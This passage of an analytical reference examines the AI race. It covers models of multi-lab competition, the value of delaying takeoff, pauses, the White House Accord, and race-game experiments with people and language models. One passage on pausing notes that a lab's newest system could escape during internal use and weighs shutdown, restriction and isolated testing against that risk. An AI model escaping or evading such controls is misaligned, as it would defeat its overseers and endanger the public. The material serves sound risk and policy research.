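To state the margin in months, suppose the careful lab is safer only because it would slow down after taking the lead. Each month of slowing then removes about as much risk as a month of acceleration adds, so at w = 1/3 the lab must be willing and able to slow down for three months for every month of acceleration it causes. The two-to-nine-month lead in Greenblatt's Plan C would offset about three weeks to three months of acceleration.

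That exchange rate favors the careful lab too much if labs that lose the race can also cause a catastrophe, because the careful lab doesn't reduce the hazard at its rivals by slowing down.

### Months lost before takeoff

All these estimates apply to months lost during takeoff, but most of the acceleration that critics attribute to careful labs happened earlier. Speeding up the approach to takeoff has a different effect because of compute overhang, the stock of chips that builds up while capability research is delayed. If takeoff starts later, labs enter it with more computing power and go through it faster.

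Gan's equations show how strong this effect can be. A lab that starts its takeoff a year late can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. That leaves far more for safety, if the lab restrains itself. If it keeps using half, its takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 18. The lab finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the delay. (These figures and the table below are calculated for this reference.)

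Delay before takeoff therefore has a drawback, because it shortens the period when researchers can study the most relevant systems. A lab that hastened the start of takeoff could use the same logic in its defense. If takeoff starts a month earlier, it starts with fewer chips and so lasts about 0.65 months longer.

Whether the defense works depends on how much people learn in a month before takeoff and on whether the number of chips is independent of the lab's actions. A new lab that attracts investors and orders data centers may also make the chips arrive sooner.

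| Learning in a month before takeoff, compared with a month of takeoff | Hazard added if chips arrive on the same dates | Hazard added if chips also arrive a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Half as much | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| None that carries over | −5.3% | 0% |

*Effect on cumulative hazard of starting takeoff one month earlier, calculated for this reference from Gan's baseline. At a 75% baseline risk, divide by four to get percentage points of catastrophe probability.*

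If chips arrive on the same dates, early acceleration is harmful only when researchers learn at least 45% as much in a month before takeoff as in a month during it. Amodei's view of 2023 implies a lower figure for the early years, so acceleration then may even have been helpful. But a lab can't claim this defense in full if it also helped start the rush to build data centers, because early acceleration never lowers the risk in the last column.

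The AI Futures Project has similar doubts about early delay. It expects slowing down now to mostly postpone the start of takeoff, with a smaller effect on how long takeoff lasts. Whether that is good or bad depends on where the danger lies. Its members agree on slowing down hard once AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about slowing down today, which some call clearly good and others neutral or weakly good. They also warn that an international pause would create "dry tinder", their term for idle computing power that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

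The group gives several reasons for starting early that Gan's model leaves out. Regulators would gain practice, and a precedent would make later limits easier to impose. Governments that plan to wait may also fail to act when the time comes, or recognize the milestone only after AI has passed it.

It is unclear how much time remains before takeoff begins. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project alone give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the first milestone. They disagree even more about how long takeoff will last. According to Gan, their median estimates run from 9 to 18 months, but some give a 10% chance that it will take more than 15 years.

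### What delay costs people now alive

In the break-even formula, a month of delay matters only through its effect on the risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the static race model, objects that people die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching such a system now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence in charge of medicine, they might face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

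(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Few people in this debate want to wait forever, so Bostrom's more useful results concern how long to delay. When the initial risk is low, he recommends launching at once unless safety research is advancing exceptionally fast. At higher risks, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderately slow pace, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

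His argument and Gan's estimate are compatible over a wide range of risks. V is also the proportional rise in humanity's chance of survival from one more month of delay. Someone who cares only about living to see a successful launch should keep waiting as long as V exceeds their chance of dying in that month. With 40 years of expected life left, that chance is about 0.21%. Gan's V is 8.3% at a baseline risk of 75% and 1.7% at 25%, so in both cases people alive today would benefit substantially from another month of takeoff. By this reference's calculation, V equals the monthly chance of dying when the baseline risk is about 3.4%. Below that, a careful lab that sped up the field would benefit people alive today, even if it made catastrophe slightly more likely.

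People's interests conflict in ways the average doesn't show. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than the young and comfortable do. His calculation leaves out future generations. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out an analysis based on minimizing existential risk. A reader who cares about everyone who might ever live should give the dangers of haste much more weight than his calculation does.

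### When in the takeoff the time comes

Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing before release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the research, instead of practicing on weaker systems. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that, so the best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier stage is also better. In one, the best launch date is 1.3 years away, though the system would have taken 5 years to build without the speedup.

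The AI Futures Project agrees that extra months are worth more when they come late in AI development. It criticizes fixed limits on research computing power because they add most of their time while AI capabilities are low and AI systems can contribute less to safety work.

If this is right, the usual defense of a careful lab becomes stronger, because each month its lead adds at the end would matter more than each month the field loses early on from its entry. But Gan's baseline implies the opposite. The table shows the effect of pausing capability research at different points, assuming that the lab resumes its old schedule afterwards.

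| Pause begins after | Capability level | Hazard avoided through knowledge | Hazard added by exposure | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| 11 months | 0.25 | 10.8% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 15 months | 0.5 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| 17 months | 0.75 | 5.7% | 18.3% | −12.7% |

*Rates per month at the start of the pause, calculated for this reference from Gan's baseline. Differences are due to rounding.*

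An early pause protects against nearly all the danger and adds almost none of its own. A pause one month before the end comes after much of the danger has passed, and it leaves a very dangerous system in use for longer.

Two assumptions produce the difference. Gan's baseline keeps the safety yield constant throughout takeoff, whereas Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect safety research to become much more productive as AI improves. The pause at 17 months would break even if the yield at that point were about 3.2 times the baseline. If the lab also moved its idle research computing power into safety work, a yield of about 1.5 times the baseline would be enough, which seems quite plausible to me.

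The other assumption is that the system stays in use during the pause. In Bostrom's model nobody has launched it yet, so only ordinary mortality continues. A lab that had just built such a system would probably be using it internally, at least for research, and it could escape. But the lab could shut it down, restrict it or test it in isolation. If these measures removed about 70% of the state hazard, the pause at 17 months would break even with no increase in the safety yield.

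A lab that plans to justify its speed with a pause at the end therefore needs a lead and also has to stop using its most capable system for much of that time, just when the system would be most valuable to the lab's research and customers. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

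## Simulated races among a few labs

Gan's takeoff model puts a value on a lost month, but it has only one lab, so it can't explain why labs would hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan adds competition among three labs. Each decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research, and each cares only about its own payoff. In the baseline, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the labs' research speed would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

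The paper is a preprint by one economist and has not yet been peer reviewed. It uses the same judgments as the estimate of V, the value of a month. A recalculation for this report from the printed formulas reproduced the main three-lab results, so the arithmetic appears sound. The model is most useful for comparing the size of different effects once labs react to one another.

### A prize for arriving early

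Each lab has its own systems and computing power, and keeps the same research share throughout takeoff. If no catastrophe happens, every lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, which stands for commercial leadership.

A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when it finishes takeoff compared with its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. At κ = 0 the winner is random, and at very high values the first lab to finish almost always wins. The baseline κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If every lab finishes a month earlier, no lab's odds change.

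A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab therefore tries to maximize

e^(−hazard) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that the industry survives. The second is the discount for waiting until the lab arrives at date T, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. The third is what the lab expects to have at that point, where p is its chance of winning the prize.

### Why each lab rushes

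A lab will accept one more month of delay if that month reduces the hazard enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and compares it with V, the reduction that a month of delay produces.

Suppose N labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its own systems carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay cuts that hazard by V/N. The lab loses r because it has to wait for its payoff. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, at a rate of κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) per month. Multiply this by Π and divide by what the lab expects to have, B + Π/N, and the proportional loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The lab accepts the month if

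V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. If a common rule delays every lab by a month, the full V counts and no lab's odds change, so the hurdle is just r.

With three labs, the baseline prize is worth three times B, which makes π one half. The racing hurdle has three parts:

- 0.25% a month for discounting.
- 0.50% because each lab ignores the two thirds of the benefit that goes to its rivals.
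- 7.5% for the contest.

The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under the common rule. Labs that would jointly slow down for a hazard cut of 0.25% therefore refuse to slow down for a cut of 8% when each chooses alone.

For the same reason, a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold. At the speed the rule sets, a lab that secretly arrived a month early would gain about 2.75% and face only 0.08% in added hazard. Enforcement therefore depends on detecting cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines detection for agreements between countries.

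### Two, three or four labs

With more labs, a careful lab needs a larger safety margin to break even, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability | Probability if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 6% |
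| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 55.5% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 83% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 87% |

*From Gan, except the five-lab hurdle and the last column, which were calculated for this reference from Gan's formulas. The first five columns hold the industry's hazard constant at any given speed.*

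Adding a third lab raises the risk by 22 percentage points, because the two incumbents increase the share of their computing power that goes into capability research from 11% to 50%. A fourth lab adds only 6 points, because labs then reach the maximum share of 95%, with the other 5% reserved for safety. At that share V is about 9.2%, still below the hurdle of 10.6%, so they would put more into research if they could. A fifth lab adds nothing in the baseline.

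In the baseline, the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. This is odd, and it matters for judging entry, because each incumbent's systems become a third less dangerous at the same speed when a third lab joins two others. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives and says it does not estimate the physical danger that an extra lab brings.

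The alternative in the last column gives each lab a fixed hazard, equal to its share in the three-lab race, so a new lab adds its own hazard without reducing anyone else's. Labs no longer keep racing harder as their number grows, because each one counts the same part of its hazard and the incentive to race peaks at three labs. By this reference's calculation, research shares are 34% with two labs, 50% with three, 43% with four and 34% with five. The total risk still rises with each added lab, because a catastrophe can begin at any of them.

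In both versions, each newcomer gets as much computing power as the incumbents already have. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, newcomers and incumbents share a fixed pool of resources.

### One lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs commits to the common rule's speed while the other two remain free to choose theirs, those two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

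| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

*Results reported by Gan.*

Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one lab holds back, the others become more likely to win the prize, which changes what they gain from speed in two opposite ways. A lab with better odds gains more from each proportional improvement in them, but it also has less left to win and more to lose. For a small act of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

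Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, more than eight times. The baseline ratio is exactly three, so a slight slowdown by one of three labs leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, and only a large one moves them. In a field of four with the same prize, restraint would tempt the others to go faster.

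The large slowdown works because it nearly removes the careful lab from the contest. By this reference's calculation, the careful lab arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of the prize. The rivals' chances rise to almost one half. Their hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.6%, enough to bring research down to 35%.

### A restrained lab or no third lab

This comparison is this reference's own. The risk is 75% if a third lab races, 57% if it restrains itself, and 53% if it doesn't exist. Someone who already runs the third lab can therefore lower the risk a lot by slowing down, but someone deciding whether to found it would do better not to.

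The 4-point difference is too small and too dependent on the hazard assumption to support a strong conclusion. In the baseline, two labs on their own put only 11% of their computing power into research, partly because each counts half the industry's hazard instead of a third. With a fixed hazard for each lab, they put in 34%, almost the same as the 35% when a restrained third lab is present. The risk is then 55.5% without the third lab and 57% with it, and most of the remaining difference comes from the restrained lab's own small hazard. So in this version, adding a very slow third lab is nearly equivalent to adding none, much as the flawless newcomer in the static race barely changed the total risk.

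A careful lab could instead keep up with its rivals and spend more on safety. If one of the three labs raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% by giving customers less, and kept half for research, the risk would be about 68%. (This figure was also calculated for this reference.) That is lower than 75%, but much higher than the risk with only two labs.

The lab in that example keeps its one-in-three chance of winning the prize, but winning doesn't improve safety, because the losing labs still finish their own takeoffs. If the first lab to finish could protect the world from the labs behind it, keeping pace would be worth more than it is in this example.

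The model also leaves out most of what a careful lab might do for others, such as safety research that protects other labs' systems. In Gan's results, a three-lab race carries a 59% risk if every lab learns about safety 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline, and 44% if every lab learns twice as fast. A third lab that raced like the others would therefore have to share enough research to speed up the whole field's safety learning by between 50% and 100% to bring the risk back to the 53% of a two-lab race.

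The third lab could also offset the risk it adds by making a common rule more likely, as Amodei hopes to do by calling for labs to pace the frontier together. If a rule had no chance without the third lab, a restrained third lab would need to raise that chance to about 8% to offset its 4 points of added risk, and a racing one would need to raise it to about 32%. Both figures assume a rule as strict as Gan's, which cuts capability research almost to zero. A milder rule would need to be more likely.

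### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs also slow down without a common rule if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then brings forward every lab's arrival equally and gains no advantage in the contest. Its research also adds to the hazard at every lab, in the same proportion as it speeds up their arrival. Each lab therefore weighs the full V against r, as a common rule would, and capability research falls to the equivalent of 0.06% of computing power. It would be 0.33% if the contest were abolished but labs kept separate frontiers.

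The result depends on labs publishing all their research immediately. A lab that publishes its findings a few months late has a head start for those months. If a lab keeps research secret, the reason to race returns, and foreign competitors can use whatever the others publish. A careful lab that published its capability research while its rivals kept theirs secret would not produce this equilibrium and might help those rivals catch up.

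The AI Futures Project proposes using the same incentive on a smaller scale. Companies would devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results from it. A company that used this computing power for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would have less need to decide which projects count as safety work.

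### A racing speed chosen in advance

Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that three labs will put half their computing power into research, and sets κ to the value that makes them choose that share. At a 50% share, V is 8.3% a month, but discounting and the disregard for rivals' losses explain only 0.75 percentage points of it. The other 7.5 points must come from the contest, the only other cause in the model. If real labs also hurry for other reasons, such as a belief that they are safer than their rivals or a fear that a hostile state will get there first, the fitted value of κ reflects those motives too.

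This also affects the comparison between two labs and three, because the two-lab figure depends on the fitted κ. If κ were half as large, three labs would put about 8% into research and the risk would be 49%, lower than the baseline risk with two labs. A change in how much the market rewards a head start can therefore matter as much as the number of labs.

The risk is 75% when labs race and 6% under a common rule. How much of that gap is due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts a third of its hazard is three times as responsive to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders,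 the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The starting risk also matters. If full-speed racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. No value of κ fits if the starting risk is below about 12%, because a month of delay then adds so little safety that labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which excludes part of the range forecasters consider plausible.

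The labs also cannot respond to one another's speed, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do, because each lab keeps the same research share throughout. The 27% may therefore understate what one lab can achieve by going first. But it could instead be too high, because the model assumes that rivals fully believe the restrained lab's commitment.

### More safety work and the White House Accord

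If all three labs had to spend more on safety, they would race faster, because each step would be less dangerous. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% of computing power lowers the racing risk from 75% to 67.5%, and raising it to 25% lowers the risk to 53.6%. At a 25% safety share, the labs put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the risk would have been about 46% by this reference's calculation, so the faster race cancels more than a quarter of the reduction that the extra safety spending would have brought.

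The model cannot explain why labs spend so little on safety. Income from customers does not count towards a lab's payoff, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety. Gan rules this out by fixing the safety share.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. It adds that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US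 AI accord*.

The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab still faces a hurdle of 8.3% a month and races as before. Audits could lower the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but the 53.6% above suggests how much that would help without a speed limit. Writing the four commitments into law would make them binding but still leave each lab free to set its own pace. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so an audit that stopped a dangerous training run would do more good than these figures indicate.

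CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed that each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns the pace of development.

A bill before Congress comes closer. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very large AI system after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, so a lab could keep developing a more capable model in-house. An order against one company would also resemble the unilateral restraint in Gan's model, because the company's rivals could continue their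 work.

The AI Futures Project has proposed something closer to a common rule. Once AI can fully automate coding, every American frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. By this reference's calculation from Gan's formulas, takeoff would then last about 33 months and carry a 12% risk. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety work to improve capabilities too, by as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research would. With that included, takeoff would last 28 months and the risk would be about 19%, still far below the 53.6% risk with the same amount of safety work when labs remain free to race.

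A government would probably need to impose a rule like this, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Gan suggests keeping limits on research and safety standards separate from any agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that this would make an antitrust exemption harmless.

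## Experiments with people and language models in a race game

The models so far derive labs' behavior from assumptions about their goals. Researchers have also tested how people, and then language models, behave in a simple AI race game. The race comes from *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han of Teesside University and three colleagues.

### The game

Two developers each need W rounds of safe work to reach "AI supremacy", and the first to get there wins a prize B. In every round, each developer chooses Safe or Unsafe. Safe work costs 1 unit and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, usually 1.5. The two also split 4 units of income each round in proportion to their speed. Each nets 1 unit per round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently and s is 1.5, the Unsafe developer nets 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

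A developer loses everything with probability p if it always chooses Unsafe, and with probability p/2 if it chooses Unsafe half the time. The loss affects only that developer, so a rival that worked safely keeps what it has.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more. The three strategies are to always choose Safe, to always choose Unsafe, or to start with Safe and then repeat the rival's last choice.

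In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Two Unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two Safe ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. They therefore do worse than a Safe pair when s(1 − p) is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

With s at 1.5, that is any risk above 33%. But Unsafe play keeps spreading at much higher risks. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival. A Safe developer gets half the prize from the first and nothing from the second, an average of one quarter. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize from the first and half from the second, an average of three quarters, and gets it s times as fast. Safe play therefore spreads only when 3s(1 − p) is below 1, or

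p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers copy one another into Unsafe play although all of them would earn more if everyone chose Safe. Below 33%, they earn more by all being Unsafe. These comparisons count only the developers' own earnings and leave out any harm to the public.

With five developers, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one of them is Unsafe and takes the prize. The lower limit stays at 33%. Long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, can have the opposite problem, in which Safe play spreads even when developers would earn more by taking the risk.

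In another version, an Unsafe developer's disaster also destroys some or all of its Safe rival's earnings. This changes nothing in a short race, because the Safe rival has already lost the prize and has few other earnings. The assumption is therefore much milder than the shared catastrophe in the preemption model, which takes away things the loser had before the race began.

### A few well-connected developers

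In the original game, every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) placed the developers in networks instead. On a grid where each developer raced its four neighbors, the results barely changed, but in networks where a few developers had many links and most had few, Unsafe play became much rarer in short races.

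They then made the best-connected developers choose Safe every time. A small minority of these developers pulled many others towards safety. In long races, one developer at the most connected point in a network of 1,000 was usually enough.

This resembles Amodei's Race to the Top, in which a prominent careful lab changes how the others behave. But in the simulation, a well-connected developer earns money from many races at once, so its neighbors see that it is successful and copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results looked much like those on the grid. A careful lab would have this influence only if it was conspicuously profitable and its rivals attributed its profits to its caution. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, compared with a thousand developers in the simulation.

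### Pairs of people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. On average it lasted 9.6 rounds. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The payoffs in each round were those given above. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. They could see their rival's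 last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winning company that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

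Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Participants should therefore have become much more careful as the risk rose, at least if they expected their rivals to do the same.

Their choices changed little with the maximum. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference.

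The drop of about 8 percentage points between the 10% group and the other two is roughly a third of a standard deviation and is barely statistically significant. One figure caption in the paper reverses its direction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its mix of nationalities was different, with 67 of its 97 members from South Africa compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The drop is no longer significant when the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

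Participants' attitudes to risk mattered even less. Before the race, each chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

### How much falling behind mattered

A rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

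Being behind, the effect in the paper's title, had a weaker influence. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. A rival's last choice therefore mattered about as much as being two steps behind, and a player needs at least four rounds of choosing Safe against a rival who chooses Unsafe to fall that far back.

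The estimate for falling behind is also fragile. Its p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. The effect doesn't appear after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, probably because Unsafe choices had put them ahead. In another analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, neither the rival's last move nor race position is significant at the 5% level.

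Fernández Domingos and Han report that they found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and that the patterns don't establish causes. Their paper's title overstates this evidence.

They explain the pattern as a fear of falling behind, but the rules could also explain it. Since only winners can suffer a setback, a player who is likely to lose can choose Unsafe and collect the higher income at little risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, losing on purpose can even be the better plan. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and then always Unsafe stays half a step behind and earns about 17 points in an average race, compared with 7 for matching the rival from the start. (The 17 was calculated for this reference.) Teams that seldom win have a similar incentive in the static race.

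### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their experiment. The title mentions frontier models, but five of the seven are small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are larger. Each model played against a copy of itself. Before each choice, a prompt gave it the round, the maximum risk, the state of the race and both players' last moves.

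Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also responded to risk in different ways:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from simulated imitation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
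| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

*Share of Unsafe choices, from Fernández Domingos and Han and Pham and colleagues. The figures for people leave out the first round.*

The predicted sharp switch comes from an evolutionary model like the one in *To regulate or not*, with strong pressure to copy successful players. Claude Opus 5 came closest to it, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. To match the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation in their model close to random.

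People also varied much more than any one language model did. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of each player's races and found eleven common patterns, which covered 87% of the races. People used all eleven. Three patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's. Similar averages can also hide different behavior. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at almost the same rate as people, but its rival's last move, the best predictor of people's choices, was of little use in predicting its next move.

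The prompt usually had a much larger effect than the level of risk. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The paper reports no such test for the seven models in the main comparison. Their choices are evidence about these models under these prompts, and there is no reason to treat them as a forecast of what companies will do.

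### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model became steadily less safe as competitors joined, contrary to what most of the theory would predict.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. However many companies there were, they shared an income of 4 units a round, and safety cost each of them 1 unit. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned 0.33 units a round with three companies, earned nothing with four and lost 0.2 with five. The prompts also grew longer, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

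GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race, but GPT-5.4-nano's hardly did. When the prompt said nothing about the executive's character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect it reversed because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. The first pair of figures is also hard to interpret, because every company is tied for the lead in the first round, when GPT-5-nano usually plays safe.

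### A careful lab in front or behind

If laggards do take more risks, a careful lab that pulls ahead may make the labs behind it less safe. If only the winner's system is dangerous, this does harm only when a laggard skimps on safety to catch up and then wins.

Let o be the chance that the careful lab leads for a time and is then overtaken, and d the risk that the chase adds to the eventual winner's system. The break-even condition becomes

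m > (a + od)/w

In the earlier example, the careful lab had a safety margin of 16 points, a 25% chance of winning and 3 points of added risk from acceleration, so its entry lowered the overall risk by 1 point. If o is 20% and d is 5 points, the chase adds 1 point of risk, which cancels the benefit. If losing labs can also cause a catastrophe, the laggards' extra risk counts even when the careful lab wins.

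A careful lab that is behind faces the same temptation. Suppose that half of its wins come from behind, and that catching up costs it 5 points of its margin each time. Its average margin falls from 16 points to 13.5. Without the other effect, entry would still help, but by only 0.4 points. With both effects, it raises the overall risk by about 0.6 points. (This extension and its numbers are this reference's own, and neither experiment can supply real values for o or d.)

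The human experiment can't test the first half of this argument, because no player could be both careful and ahead. A player could take the lead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, whereas real labs can lead through talent or money. The experiment also never varied the number of rivals, so it doesn't show what effect an extra competitor has.

It is also unclear which way the private setback biases the results. If a catastrophe at a losing lab would kill its own staff along with everyone else, the lab has a reason for caution that a losing participant did not have. But the lab also has more to fear from a careless leader, so it may hurry if it thinks it is safer. Participants also risked only a few pounds in a 20-minute session, and they answered to no board, investors or regulator.

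How labs respond to a rival's last move may matter more for a careful lab than how they respond to their position in the race. If labs behave as the participants did, a careful lab can make its rivals somewhat safer by letting them see its precautions, even when it is in second place. It would also have to resist copying rivals that cut corners, which participants often failed to do.

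## Evidence on how much a careful lab speeds up the field

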